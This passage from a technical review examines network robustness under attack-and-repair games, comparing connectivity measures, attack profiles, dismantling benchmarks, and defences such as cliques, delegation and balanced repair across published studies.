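(The upper limit does not apply to a graph in which every pair of nodes shares an edge.) A large a therefore guarantees that no small cut exists, but a small or moderate value guarantees much less. A ring of six nodes and a star of six, in which one hub is linked to five others, both have an a of exactly 1. The ring stays connected after losing any one node, but removing the star's hub isolates the other five nodes.

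Once a graph has split, a is no use for measuring the damage, because, as *Spectral Measure of Robustness in Complex Networks* (2008) points out, it is zero for every disconnected graph. That includes both 9 + 1 and 5 + 5. The paper proposes natural connectivity instead:

K = ln((1/N) Σ exp(μᵢ)),

where the μᵢ are the eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of nodes that share an edge and 0 elsewhere. K reflects the number of closed walks, routes that return to their starting point, with long ones counting for less. It gives different values to 9 + 1 and 5 + 5, at 5.70 and 2.42, but the connected path gets only 0.76. K depends heavily on how densely nodes are linked, so a densely linked graph can score well even if it is in pieces.

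*Graph measures and network robustness* (2013) surveyed fourteen measures and found that several, including connectivity numbers and algebraic connectivity, may not change when an edge is added. This is a drawback in a repair game, where the defender may repair the graph by adding edges. Only two of the fourteen, average inverse path length and the clustering coefficient, worked on disconnected graphs. The clustering coefficient measures how often a node's neighbours are also linked to each other.

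Schwarze and colleagues report that spectral scores disagreed on how to rank networks even when the networks all had the same number of edges. Where scores do agree, they may do so simply because most of them rise as a graph gains edges.

### Scoring recovery

A score calculated from one graph cannot measure resilience, because it doesn't account for what the defender will do next. In the six-node ring game, one repair rule kept the graph connected forever, while another kept it connected for about 2.1 attack turns on average. Both started from the same ring, so any score calculated from that ring alone would be the same for both.

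Schwarze and colleagues separate the two properties by plotting performance over time. Robustness depends on how far performance drops when the disturbance comes, and resilience on how long it takes to recover. In the game's notation, if Q is any of the scores above for which higher is better, each round gives two measurements:

- loss in round t = Q(Gₜ₋₁) − Q(Hₜ)
- recovery in round t = Q(Hₜ) to Q(Gₜ), or Q(Gₜ) − Q(Hₜ).

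Measuring damage only after repairs would hide the losses. Schwarze and colleagues give the example of an inspector who checks a power grid every morning at eight. If the grid has many blackouts lasting a few seconds, the inspector will probably miss them and conclude that the grid is robust, when it is fragile but recovers quickly. Cartledge and Nelson avoided this problem in their sample game by plotting damage at the start and end of each turn. The damage was worst by the end of the fourth turn, after which the graph had rebuilt itself enough to withstand further attacks.

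An experimenter can summarize a whole game in one number by averaging Q(Hₜ) over T rounds. The average reflects both losses and earlier repairs, but it can hide the difference between steady damage and sudden collapse. If one network keeps all its survivors in a single component for nine rounds and falls to S = 0.1 in the tenth, and another has S = 0.91 in every round, both average 0.91. But the first network lasts nine rounds before disconnection, while the second is already disconnected in the first round.

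Any score taken over many rounds depends on the attack, the repair rule and the budgets as well as the starting graph. Studies of equilibrium play remove some of this dependence by using the result when both sides choose their best strategies. When the attack and repair rules are fixed instead, we can conclude that a difference in score results from the graph's shape only if everything else was the same.

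## Fixed attack profiles and how four kinds of graph stand up to them

An attack profile is Mallory's fixed rule for choosing targets, which Cartledge and Nelson write as a three-letter code. The first letter is the measure that ranks the targets: D for degree, B for betweenness or C for closeness. The second is E if Mallory removes edges or V, for "vertex", if he removes nodes. The third is H if he takes the target with the highest value or L if he takes the lowest. Under B-V-H, for example, Mallory removes the node with the highest betweenness, recalculates the betweenness of the remaining nodes, and removes the highest again. He breaks ties at random.

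The code allows twelve combinations, but Cartledge and Nelson rank edges only by betweenness, which leaves eight.

### Eight profiles on one small graph

They tried all eight on a small sample graph. *Connectivity Damage to a Graph* (Cartledge and Nelson, 2011) lists the 27 edges of a 21-node graph. It is evidently the same graph, because playing D-V-H, B-V-H and B-E-H on it by hand gives exactly the results in the 2010 paper.

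The graph has two clusters, nodes 1 to 8 and nodes 12 to 21. Two chains connect them, 5–9–10–12 and 6–11–20. Node 1's only edge goes to node 2, and node 21's only edge goes to node 14.

The table gives the first target under each profile and the number of removals needed to disconnect the graph or reduce it to one node. When several targets tied, Cartledge and Nelson followed every choice as a separate game, so the mean covers all these games.

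| Profile | First target | Removals, fewest to most | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-V-H | Node 2, 5, 12 or 20 | 1 to 2 | 1.87 |
| B-V-H | Node 5 | 2 | 2 |
| C-V-H | Node 12 or 20 | 2 | 2 |
| B-E-H | Edge 11–20 | 2 | 2 |
| B-E-L | Edge 2–3 | 6 | 6 |
| D-V-L | Node 1 or 21 | 4 to 20 | 15.57 |
| B-V-L | Node 1, 3, 19 or 21 | 15 to 20 | 19.56 |
| C-V-L | Node 21 | 17 to 20 | 19.89 |

The four H profiles attack the core of the graph and finish quickly. The L profiles work inwards from its periphery. A game of 20 removals has reduced the graph to a single node without splitting it.

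D-V-H is the best profile here if only speed counts. One of its four possible first targets is node 2, and removing it isolates node 1 and ends the game immediately. Cartledge and Nelson still call B-V-H the best because it is the most destructive at the core. B-V-H removes node 5 and then node 20, which leaves pieces of 11 and 8 nodes, whereas removing node 2 leaves pieces of 19 and 1. The better profile therefore depends on whether the score is the time to disconnection or the size of the largest component.

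The quickest possible attack removes a single node, either 2 or 14. B-V-H never finds this attack, because each of these nodes connects only one other node to the rest of the graph and so lies on relatively few shortest paths. Their betweenness is about a third of node 5's.

The closeness rows of the table contradict the paper's text. Cartledge and Nelson recommend C-V-L because low closeness marks a central node under their definition, but in the table C-V-H wins in two removals and C-V-L takes nearly 20. This is probably because their software, the igraph package for R, uses the reciprocal definition, which makes C-V-H the attack on the most central node. A check by hand supports this explanation. Nodes 12 and 20 have the smallest sum of distances, 60. An attacker who always removes the node with the smallest sum can play four different games, all lasting two removals, which matches the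 published result for C-V-H.

### Ranking once or after every removal

An attacker can also rank the targets once, at the start, and work down the list. On the 21-node graph, nodes 5, 12 and 20 have the highest initial betweenness, in that order. An attacker with a fixed list removes 5 and then 12, which cuts off only nodes 9 and 10. But once node 5 is gone, the chain through 9 and 10 no longer connects the clusters, and every path between them runs through node 20. An attacker who recalculates betweenness removes node 20 next and splits the graph into parts of 11 and 8 nodes.

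Holme, Kim and colleagues compared fixed and recomputed rankings, by degree and by betweenness, in *Attack vulnerability of complex networks* (2002). They tested attacks without repair on a network of 2,010 scientists linked by joint papers, an Internet map, and several model graphs with 1,500 nodes and an average degree of 6. The table shows how much of the original average inverse path length remained after the attacker removed 1 percent of the nodes.

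| Network | Degree, fixed | Degree, recomputed | Betweenness, fixed | Betweenness, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Internet map | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Small-world | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Power-law | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

At this early stage, recomputing the ranking makes a large difference only for betweenness on the small-world graph. It matters more as the attack goes on and the graph looks less like the one the attacker first ranked. On the network of scientists, the average inverse path length eventually rose under the fixed betweenness ranking because the attacker was removing nodes that had already broken off, which raised the average for the rest.

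Recomputing the ranking helped the attacker in almost every case. The exception was degree on the small-world graph. With about a quarter of the nodes removed, the recomputed degree ranking did the least damage of the four. Nodes in this graph start with nearly equal degrees, and always removing the node with the highest current degree keeps them nearly equal, which spreads the damage thinly around the ring.

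Unlike Cartledge and Nelson, Holme and colleagues also tried ranking edges by degree, defined as the product of the degrees of an edge's two ends. Attacks using this ranking worked poorly. On the random graph, the largest component stayed almost whole until about 70 percent of the edges were gone. This is because the attacks remove edges between well-connected nodes, while the edges that hold a graph together often lead to poorly connected ones.

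Later studies mostly agree that attacks are more efficient when rankings are recomputed. *Efficiency of attack strategies on complex model and real-world networks* found this in a 2013 comparison of fixed and recomputed rankings. Betweenness was the best measure on all the real networks, except when an email network was attacked from a fixed list. On that network, all the attacks were equally efficient until they had removed 12 percent of the nodes. According to the paper, a fixed list is the realistic model when all removals happen at once, as in a vaccination campaign.

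*Vulnerability of weighted networks* gives a counterexample. It studies a weighted network, in which each edge has a strength, such as the amount of traffic it carries. Removing one node hardly changed the ranking of the remaining nodes, and even an attack that followed a fixed list did damage very quickly. An attacker could therefore plan the whole attack from a map of the intact network.

Recomputing betweenness also takes a lot of computation. With the best algorithm that Holme and colleagues knew of, one ranking takes time proportional to the number of nodes multiplied by the number of edges, and the attacker has to repeat it after every removal. A repeated game allows a compromise, in which the attacker makes one new ranking at the start of each turn. With 100 removals per turn, this avoids 99 out of every 100 rankings, but later removals are based on a ranking that doesn't account for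 the earlier ones in that turn.

### How the unsupervised small-world graph grows

Cartledge and Nelson's main experiment used the three standard families and a fourth graph, the "unsupervised small-world" graph, which they designed so that web objects could build it themselves. The Watts–Strogatz method doesn't allow this, because it starts from a complete ring that has to be rewired by someone who can see all of it.

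In the new graph, nodes join one at a time. Cartledge and Nelson, in *Unsupervised Creation of Small World Networks for the Preservation of Digital Objects*, describe how a newcomer, which they call a wandering node, finds its place:

1. The newcomer is introduced to one existing node and receives a list of that node's neighbours.
2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number exceeds a threshold β, the two nodes form a link.
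3. If not, the newcomer moves on to another node it has heard of, collects that node's list of neighbours as well, and draws again.
4. After its first link the newcomer stops wandering. It then links to a fraction γ of the other nodes on its list, including some that it failed to link with and some that it never approached.

Every newcomer ends up with at least one link, so the graph is always connected. Most of a newcomer's links go to nodes near one another, which produces the many triangles typical of a small-world graph. No node needs information about the whole network. *A Framework for Web Object Self-Preservation* (Cartledge, 2014) reports that distances and clustering in the finished graph are comparable to those in ordinary small-world graphs.

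The two parameters also determine how many edges the graph has. At β = 0.95, each attempt succeeds 1 time in 20, so a newcomer needs about 20 attempts to make its first link, unless it runs out of candidates first. If γ is also 0.95, it then links to nearly all of the 19 or so nodes that it failed with, plus most of those it only heard about. Each newcomer would add at least 19 edges on average, making the average degree at least about 38. Cartledge and Nelson used these two values for the graph whose degrees they plotted. For the attacks, they tried four values of each parameter, combined with several policies for choosing which nodes to approach.

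### The thousand-node experiment

Cartledge and Nelson report that each standard graph had 1,000 nodes and used the budgets and repair rule given earlier. The unsupervised small-world graph had its own repair rule, in which randomly selected nodes searched for new links using the same growth rule, β and γ as before.

This table shows how many nodes or edges Mallory had to remove to disconnect each graph. The values for the unsupervised small-world graph are ranges because it was built with many different settings.

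| Graph | D-V-H | B-V-H | C-V-H | B-E-H | B-E-L | Other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31 | 14 | 23 | 6 | 344 | 99 |
| Power-law | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| Small-world | 65 | 10 | 21 | 85 | 355 | 99 |
| Unsupervised small-world | 65–99 | 35–99 | 70–90 | 13–60 | 1,100–31,000 | 99 |

Cartledge and Nelson's main conclusions are that B-V-H is the attacker's best profile, that small-world graphs are more robust and resilient than random or power-law graphs, and that unsupervised small-world graphs are better still. According to the abstract, an attacker needs to remove a single edge from a power-law graph, as few as 1 percent of the nodes from a random graph, 14 percent from a small-world graph and 17 percent from an unsupervised small-world graph.

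These percentages do not match the table. For a graph of 1,000 nodes, the lowest node counts are 1.4 percent for the random graph, 1 percent for the small-world graph and 3.5 percent for the unsupervised graph. The table does contain the figure 14, but as a node count for the random graph.

The entries of 99 are also doubtful, because it would be a strange coincidence if three different profiles needed exactly 99 removals on all four graphs. Mallory had 100 removals per turn, so the simulation may have stopped there. Or some of the graphs may have had only 100 nodes, since reducing 100 nodes to one takes 99 removals. Not every graph in the table can have been that small, because 100 nodes can have at most 4,950 edges and Mallory removed as many as 31,000 from one of the unsupervised graphs. On either reading, the attack failed to disconnect the graph, and the entry doesn't show how long a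 larger graph would have lasted.

The table also does not test repair. Its caption mentions only removals, and every node attack and every B-E-H attack ended within 99 removals, before Alice's first turn. Only the B-E-L attacks on three of the graphs were long enough to include a repair turn. The table therefore measures robustness and gives almost no information about resilience.

The evidence on repair comes from the ten-turn sample game, in which a power-law graph held out against D-V-H after heavy early damage. One plausible reason is that Mallory had destroyed the original hubs, while Alice's new links, placed without regard to degree, made the graph more like a random one. But a single game on one kind of graph cannot show that another kind recovers better. The unsupervised graph also has its own repair rule, so if it did recover better, the cause could be either the rule or the graph's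 shape.

### Shape or number of edges

The conclusion about power-law graphs depends on how Cartledge and Nelson built theirs. Removing one edge disconnected the graph even when Mallory chose the edge with the lowest betweenness. This happens in a tree, which preferential attachment produces when each new node adds one edge, the default in igraph. A tree has the fewest edges that can connect 1,000 nodes, so any tree would have failed just as fast, with or without hubs. If each new node had added two edges, removing one edge would generally not have disconnected the graph.

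The unsupervised graphs are at the other extreme. If the one that lost 31,000 edges before it split had 1,000 nodes, its average degree was at least 62, compared with just under 2 for the tree. More edges mean more separate paths between nodes, so a graph this dense ought to be hard to disconnect whatever its shape. Showing that the growth rule itself helps would have required a comparison with random and small-world graphs that had the same number of edges.

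The ranking of random and small-world graphs is less clear than the conclusions suggest. The small-world graph lasted longer under D-V-H (65 removals to 31) and B-E-H (85 to 6). The random graph was slightly ahead under C-V-H, and it lasted longer (14 to 10) under B-V-H, the profile that Cartledge and Nelson consider the most dangerous. Holme and colleagues, whose model graphs all had the same size and average degree, found the random graph the most robust. These comparisons favour the random graph against an attacker who knows the whole network. The small-world graph does better against an attacker who can only count the edges at each vertex, because degree is a poor guide to which of its vertices matter most.

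The table supports B-V-H as the best way to choose nodes. It needed the fewest removals on the random and small-world graphs, tied on the power-law graph, and had the lowest minimum on the unsupervised graphs. Removing edges instead of nodes can take fewer removals, though. Removing six edges disconnected the random graph, compared with 14 nodes. The six edges probably all belonged to one poorly connected node. Every path to such a node must use one of its few edges, which gives them a high betweenness.

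This also shows how far B-V-H was from the best attack on nodes. Since κ never exceeds λ, if removing six edges can disconnect a graph, removing six or fewer well-chosen nodes can too. Assuming each row describes one graph, Mallory removed 14 nodes when six or fewer would have been enough.

### Better attacks than a simple ranking

When the game ends at the first disconnection, the best single strike is easy to calculate, because a computer can find a graph's smallest cut quickly. Network dismantling, which seeks the smallest set of nodes whose removal breaks a network into small pieces, is much harder. *Collective-Influence-Guided Feedback-Vertex-Set Selection for Network Dismantling* (2026) explains that this problem is NP-hard and that exact solutions are infeasible for large networks. NP-hard means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the network's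 size. Researchers usually do not know the true minimum, so they compare approximate methods with one another.

CoreHD is one of the simplest improvements on degree. The attacker first sets aside every node with only one edge, then any node that this leaves with only one, and so on. What remains is the 2-core, the part of the network that contains its loops. The attacker removes the node with the highest degree within the core, finds the new core, and repeats. On the 21-node graph, this sets aside nodes 1 and 21, so node 2 drops to degree 3 and nodes 5, 12 and 20 tie as the top targets. If the attacker starts with 5 or 20, the other one comes next, and the graph splits into parts of 11 and 8 nodes. Recomputed betweenness gives the same result, but CoreHD only requires the attacker to count edges.

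The *NetBreaker* benchmark shows how much such methods gain on real networks. It measures the share of nodes an attacker must remove to shrink the largest component to a tenth of the original network's size. Some methods ran out of time or memory on the larger networks, so the table also shows how many of the 185 networks each method completed.

| Method | Median share removed | Networks completed |
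|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.773 | 100% |
| Betweenness, fixed | 0.234 | 87% |
| Degree, fixed | 0.200 | 100% |
| Degree, recomputed | 0.161 | 100% |
| FINDER (learned) | 0.153 | 100% |
| MIND (learned) | 0.147 | 85.4% |
| BPD | 0.107 | 98.4% |
| CoreHD | 0.107 | 100% |
| Betweenness, recomputed | 0.103 | 67% |

CoreHD needs a third fewer removals than recomputed degree and typically takes less than two seconds. BPD does equally well by estimating which nodes are most likely to belong to the smallest set that breaks every loop. Recomputed betweenness has the lowest median in the table, but it did not finish on any network with more than 100,000 nodes, so its median comes from a smaller and easier set. It is still a strong attack on networks of fewer than 10,000 nodes, which include all the graphs in Cartledge and Nelson's experiment. Fixed betweenness does worse than fixed degree, probably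 because each removal reroutes so many paths that the original ranking is soon out of date.

Learned methods train a neural network or similar model to choose targets. FINDER, for instance, learns by trial and error on training networks and is then applied to new ones. *Learning Network Dismantling Without Handcrafted Inputs* (2025) introduced MIND and scales scores so that MIND always gets 100 and weaker attacks get more. On fifteen biological and social networks, recomputed degree scored between 100.6 and 132.4, so MIND was better on all of them, though sometimes only slightly. Min-Sum, an older method without learning, scored between 114 and 176 on the same networks.

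In *NetBreaker*, by contrast, Min-Sum has a median score of 0.109, well ahead of MIND's 0.147 (lower is better), and learned methods do not consistently beat the best of the others. The two comparisons use different networks and scores, which may explain much of the disagreement, but *NetBreaker*'s test is larger and more uniform, and its results favour the older methods. *Collective-Influence-Guided Feedback-Vertex-Set Selection* adds that the leading methods are often only a percentage point or two apart, which is too little to tell which part of a method produced the advantage.

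None of these attacks faced a defender who repairs the network, and those that need the fewest removals may lose some of their advantage against one. CoreHD leaves a network largely connected until late in the attack, so a defender who gets a turn before the collapse still has a connected network to repair. In *NetBreaker*, an average of 58 percent of node pairs could still communicate on the way to the target, compared with 42 percent under recomputed degree. When the network did collapse, a single removal typically cut the largest component by 18 percent of the original network.

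## Repair by reshaping the network: rings, cliques and delegation

Besides replacing lost nodes, a defender can rearrange the links among the surviving nodes to remove the weak points the attacker targets. Nagaraja and Anderson tested several ways of doing this, and later studies of repeated attack and repair build on their experiment.

The simulations used a power-law network of 400 nodes, grown by preferential attachment from 40 initial nodes. Nodes were added ten at a time, each with three edges, which gives 1,080 edges plus any among the initial 40 nodes. In each round the attacker destroyed the ten nodes with the highest degree or the highest betweenness, ten new nodes joined, and the network could then rewire itself. The attacker had a map of the whole network, while the defending nodes had only local information. The games ran for about 30 rounds, enough for the attacker to destroy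 about 300 nodes.

### Replacing what was lost

The two simplest defences involve no rewiring. Under random replacement, each new node links to each node already present with probability p, which is k/390 for the first newcomer in a round and k/399 for the last, so each newcomer gets about k edges. This was meant to gradually remove the network's hubs and turn it into a random graph. Under preferential replacement, newcomers favour linking to well-connected nodes, as the original nodes did.

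Neither defence helped much. Under the degree attack, the network fragmented in two rounds without replacements, three with random replacement and four with preferential replacement.

A rough calculation shows why new nodes cannot replace the edges lost with the hubs. Under preferential attachment, a node's degree is inversely proportional to the square root of its joining step, so the oldest fraction f of the nodes has about √f of all edge ends. The ten biggest hubs make up 2.5 percent of the network but have about 16 percent of the edge ends, and destroying them removes about 300 edges. Ten new nodes with three edges each add back only 30, so the network has as many nodes as before but is much sparser.

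By the same formula, the network collapsed surprisingly fast. After two rounds without replacements, the attacker has destroyed 20 hubs, which hold about 22 percent of the edge ends. A node with three edges would lose all of them only about one time in a hundred, so a network grown by the standard recipe should still be mostly in one piece. Nagaraja and Anderson do not report how they linked the first 40 nodes, and an unusual core may have made their network more fragile. They tested every defence against the same attack on the same kind of network, so the comparison between defences is still valid, but two rounds is probably not a typical lifetime for a power-law network.

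### Splitting a hub into a ring or a clique

The other defences break up the hubs themselves. The idea for the first came from the cryptographer David Chaum's "dining cryptographers", who pass messages around a ring in a way that hides who sent them. Nagaraja and Anderson hoped that a ring of ordinary-looking nodes could do the work of a hub without attracting attack. A ring forms in four steps:

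1. A node whose degree has become dangerously high recruits n − 1 others. It starts with the newest nodes and turns to its own neighbours if there are too few. It cannot recruit members of existing rings.
2. The recruits drop all their existing links.
3. The n nodes link up in a ring.
4. The former hub shares its outside links evenly among the members.

The second defence, modelled on the revolutionary cell, replaces the hub with a clique, a group in which every member has a link to every other. The only other difference from the first defence is that the hub recruits only low-degree neighbours when new nodes run out.

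Suppose a hub with 40 edges splits into a group of eight, adding only new nodes, and each member takes over five of the outside links. In a ring, each member also links to two others, for a degree of 7, while in a clique it links to all seven others, for a degree of 12. Judging by degree alone, members of the ring are therefore harder to identify as important than members of the clique.

But cliques did far better than rings. Rings postponed the collapse to about the twelfth round. After that, the network was almost completely disconnected, which was worse than the outcome with random replacement. Changing the size of the rings made little difference. With cliques, a few nodes broke off in each round, but the rest of the network stayed connected throughout.

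One reason is that a clique stays connected when it loses members. A clique of eight that loses two becomes a clique of six. If a ring of eight loses two members at random, it splits into two pieces five times out of seven, and the pieces can then reach each other only through outside contacts. Rings also slow communication, since members on opposite sides of a ring of eight are four steps apart. The average inverse path length of the network with rings fell steadily under the betweenness attack.

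The defences also have opposite effects on the number of edges. If each recruit arrives with three edges, forming a group of n nodes sacrifices 3(n − 1) edges. A ring adds n edges, while a clique adds n(n − 1)/2.

| Group size | Edges dropped | Net change with a ring | Net change with a clique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | −7 | −2 |
| 8 | 21 | −13 | +7 |
| 11 | 30 | −19 | +25 |
| 20 | 57 | −37 | +133 |

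Each ring makes the network sparser, which probably explains why rings ended up doing worse than random replacement. Cliques of more than six nodes make it denser, so part of the clique's advantage may come from having more edges, regardless of how they are arranged.

Anderson, Moore and colleagues (2007), in *Incentives and Information Security*, drew the broader lesson that building peer-to-peer systems on rings was a bad idea, citing Chord, a system for finding data across many computers, as an example. The experiment only weakly supports this, because Chord puts all its members in one large ring with long-range shortcuts, whereas the simulation used many small rings without shortcuts, each replacing a hub.

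### What a betweenness attack finds

After cliques withstood the degree attack, Nagaraja and Anderson looked for an attack that would beat them. The best they found was to target the nodes with the highest betweenness. This was no better than the degree attack against random replacement, where both halved the largest component within two or three rounds, and only very slightly better against rings. But it was much more effective against cliques. The largest component stayed at about 400 nodes until round 14, when the network suddenly split, leaving a largest component of about 200 nodes that remained stable.

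Degree is a poor guide to targets in a network of cliques because most of a member's edges lead to others in the same clique. A member with no links outside its clique of 20 has a degree of 19, but removing it cuts nobody off. Its betweenness is zero because the other members are all directly connected. Node X in the seven-node graph, by contrast, has only two edges but is the sole connection between two groups. In a network of large cliques, a degree attack would leave such a node until almost last, while a betweenness attack would remove it first.

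In the simulation, the members of a clique share the hub's outside links, so the contrast is less extreme. Some of these links lead to nodes that are easy to reach by other routes, while others are among the few connections to a distant part of the network. Degree counts all of them equally, but betweenness gives more weight to the links with few alternatives.

Studies of attack without repair are consistent with this. Holme and colleagues found that the link between degree and betweenness weakened when they added triangles to a power-law network. In such a network, a hub's low-degree neighbour can often carry the same traffic as the hub. *Self-Healing Protocols for Connectivity Maintenance in Unstructured Overlays* (2015) reports that degree and betweenness attacks usually have comparable effects on power-law networks, but that in clustered networks the nodes with the highest betweenness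 may be those that join different clusters. A defender who forms cliques turns a power-law network into a clustered one, which protects it against the degree attack but gives a new advantage to an attacker who can calculate betweenness.

A defender who tracked only the size of the largest component would have had no warning of the split at round 14. The average inverse path length, however, had been falling steadily for many rounds, probably because the attack was removing the connections between cliques and forcing messages to take longer routes.

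Larger cliques limited the damage. Nagaraja and Anderson tried six sizes from 5 to 20. The network still split after about 14 rounds, but the surviving component had almost 300 nodes with cliques of 20, compared with about 150 with cliques of 8. A clique of 20 needs 19 recruits, and only ten new nodes join in each round, so the hub also has to recruit neighbours, which give up their own links.

### Delegation

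Delegation reduces a hub's degree without any recruits. Suppose a busy node H has neighbours D and B. H chooses D as its deputy, D links to B, and H drops its own link to B. H now has one edge fewer. If D and B were not already linked, D has one more and the total number of edges stays the same. H can still reach B through D, so the move cannot disconnect the network. Nagaraja and Anderson compare this to a busy leader who passes new recruits on to a colleague.

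The drawback of delegation is that it takes dozens of rounds to protect a network against the degree attack, while an unprotected power-law network lasts only two or three. It is useful only if it starts well before the first attack, and Nagaraja and Anderson suggest starting about 20 rounds earlier. Against the betweenness attack, delegation on its own delayed the network's break-up until about round 14 but did not prevent it.

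They got their best result by combining delegation with cliques. The network used delegation before the attacks and began forming cliques when they started. It took longer to reach a stable size than with cliques alone, and the surviving component was larger. They call the combination "rather better" but don't say by how much. Their explanation is that delegation delays and slows the increase in path length that normally follows the loss of hubs. The comparison favours the combined defence, though, because it had many rounds of preparation that the clique defence lacked.

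### A search for counter-strategies

In Nagaraja and Anderson's stepwise search, defenders countered the degree attack by forming cliques, attackers countered cliques by targeting nodes with high betweenness, and defenders countered that attack by delegating before forming cliques. The table summarizes the results.

| Defence | Degree attack | Betweenness attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | Splits in 2 rounds | Splits in 2 or 3 rounds |
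| Random replacement | Splits in 3 rounds | Halved in 2 or 3 rounds |
| Preferential replacement | Splits in 4 rounds | Not reported |
| Rings | Collapses after about 12 rounds | Collapses after about 12 rounds |
| Cliques | Stays connected apart from a few nodes | Splits at round 14, leaving about 200 nodes |
| Delegation | Not reported | Breaks up after about 14 rounds |
| Delegation, then cliques | Not reported | Larger component survives than with cliques alone |

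A search like this can cycle if each new defence is vulnerable to an older attack. Anderson and colleagues argue that this does not happen here. A degree attack works well when a few nodes have far more edges than the rest. Cliques and delegation both make degrees more equal, so neither should make this older attack more effective. The argument is plausible, but the table has no result for a degree attack on the combined defence.

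The search also stopped after a move by the defender. Nagaraja and Anderson do not report looking for a new attack on the combined defence, so that defence may be only the latest strategy in the sequence and not the best available. They had hoped to find strategies that do well against most opponents, as "tit for tat" (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The betweenness attack comes closest, since it did about as well as the degree attack or better against every defence that faced both.

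Arnold, Masad and colleagues later automated such a search in *Network Disruption and Recovery* (2014), using a genetic algorithm, which keeps the more successful strategies, mixes them and makes small random changes. All 25 runs settled on similar strategies, with the attacker targeting nodes with high betweenness and the defender adding links to nodes with low betweenness. However, each side could combine only three basic rules, none of which involved rings, cliques or delegation, so the result does not show whether the earlier search would have settled.

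The original experiment is also limited in what it can show about any single defence. Kim and Anderson point out that it covered only one scenario, a power-law network of 400 nodes, and that most games gave each side a budget of ten nodes. Nagaraja and Anderson defined a better defence as one that forces the attacker to use a larger budget, but their main comparisons fix the budget and measure how long the network lasts and how much of it survives, so we do not know whether cliques would still hold against a degree attack that destroyed 20 nodes per round. Their graphs show one curve for each combination of attack and defence, but not how much the results varied between runs. They also do not give the degree at which a node starts forming a ring or clique, which affects how many of these groups form.

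The simulated network recruits ten nodes per round even after it has broken into pieces. A real network that keeps losing members might find it harder to attract new ones, and Nagaraja and Anderson list this among the extensions to test. They also suggest that their results may help explain why successful insurgent groups have used cells. However, a clandestine cell typically restricts outside contacts to one or two members, so that a captured member can betray fewer others. The simulation doesn't model betrayal, and its cliques spread outside contacts evenly among their members.

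The most serious limitation is that defenders can add and rewire edges without limit. A clique of 20 has 190 internal edges, so six such cliques have 1,140, more than the 1,080 edges the original network gained as it grew. An experimenter would have to give every defence the same number of edges to find out how much of the benefit comes from the shape of a clique.

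## Repair when edges cost something: where new nodes should connect

Nagaraja and Anderson's cliques depend on an unlimited supply of edges. In an experiment published in 2013, Kim and Anderson limited the number of edges and tested where new nodes should attach.

Their defender adds k_d nodes per round and cannot rewire. Each new node gets m edges, where m is the original graph's average degree times the weight w, rounded to a whole number. If the average degree is 8 and w is 0.5, each new node gets four edges.

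Even a crude repair rule can block a very good attack if the defender has enough nodes and edges. Kim and Anderson therefore rate an attack by how many nodes and edges it forces the defender to use, and a repair rule by how small w or k_d can be while the network still holds together.

### Three rules for placing a new node

Under random repair, a new node is equally likely to attach to any existing node. Under preferential repair, its chance of attaching to a node is proportional to that node's degree, as in Barabási and Albert's recipe. Balanced repair favours nodes that few shortest paths run through, and attaches to node u with probability

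p(u) = (b(u) + ε)⁻¹ / Σᵥ (b(v) + ε)⁻¹,

where b(u) is the betweenness of u and ε is a very small constant that prevents division by zero.

The constant ε has a large effect. If it were one millionth, a node with a betweenness of 0 would be about 10,000 times as likely to get a link as one with a betweenness of 0.01. New nodes therefore attach almost entirely to nodes with zero betweenness, as long as there are enough of them. These include nodes with a single edge, nodes whose neighbours are all linked to one another, and nodes that an attack has cut off from the rest of the graph by removing all their edges. Balanced repair is therefore likely to reconnect the nodes that were cut off. Random repair reconnects them only by chance, and preferential repair never does, because a node with no edges has a probability of 0 of being chosen.

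The seven-node graph from the start shows the difference. Its two triangles, A-B-C and D-E-F, connect only through X, and removing A, D or X splits it. A new node with two edges eliminates all three weak points only if one edge goes to B or C and the other to E or F.

| Repair rule | What the defender needs to know | Chance of eliminating all weak points |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Which nodes exist | 19% |
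| Preferential | The degree of every node | 14% |
| Balanced | The whole network | 67% |

Balanced repair also takes the most computation, since the defender recalculates betweenness for each new node. This requires a complete map of the network, which is hard to reconcile with Kim and Anderson's assumption that the defender does not know which nodes and edges have disappeared. A defender with a complete map in every round could identify them by comparing it with the previous round's map.

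### Fifteen networks, a hundred rounds

Kim and Anderson tested the rules on twelve artificial networks of about 600 nodes and three real ones with 1,133 to 1,574 nodes. The real networks were a company's email contacts, political blogs from around the 2004 US presidential election, and air routes between US airports. The attacker removed nodes at random, by highest degree, or by highest betweenness. In the main runs, each side had a budget of ten nodes per round, w ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the score was the size of the largest component after 100 rounds.

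By then the attacker has destroyed 1,000 nodes, more than most of these networks had at the start. Even if the attacker chose targets at random, only about 19 percent of the original nodes in a 600-node network would survive. The final graph therefore depends mostly on the repair rule, and the original shape matters less than it would in a short game.

Random removal did little harm, and with w = 1 all three repair rules kept the largest component at its original size. Under targeted attacks on the sparser of the two random graphs, also with w = 1, balanced repair kept the largest component intact for 100 rounds, whether the attack was by degree or by betweenness. With random or preferential repair, the component shrank by half within 40 rounds, and the graph had completely fragmented by the end. Even with w = 1.5, those two rules did not add enough edges to withstand the degree attack.

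For each network, the table shows the weight that Kim and Anderson list with the best defence, which is apparently the smallest weight that worked. The number of edges per new node follows from their formula for m. Chord, Hypergrid and the content-addressable network are designs for peer-to-peer systems, PRU models less structured ones, and the transit-stub graph is modelled on the layout of the Internet.

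| Network | Average degree | w | Edges per new node | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, sparse | 3.2 | 0.8 | 3 | None |
| Random, dense | 5.9 | 0.5 | 3 | None |
| Power-law, sparse | 3.9 | 0.9 | 4 | None |
| Power-law, dense | 7.8 | 0.5 | 4 | None |
| Chord, sparse | 4.0 | 0.7 | 3 | None |
| Chord, dense | 8.0 | 0.5 | 4 | None |
| Hypergrid, sparse | 3.7 | 0.7 | 3 | None |
| Hypergrid, dense | 7.1 | 0.5 | 4 | None |
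| Small-world | 8.0 | 0.5 | 4 | None |
| Content-addressable | 18.0 | 0.5 | 9 | None |
| Transit-stub | 4.1 | 0.9 | 4 | Small |
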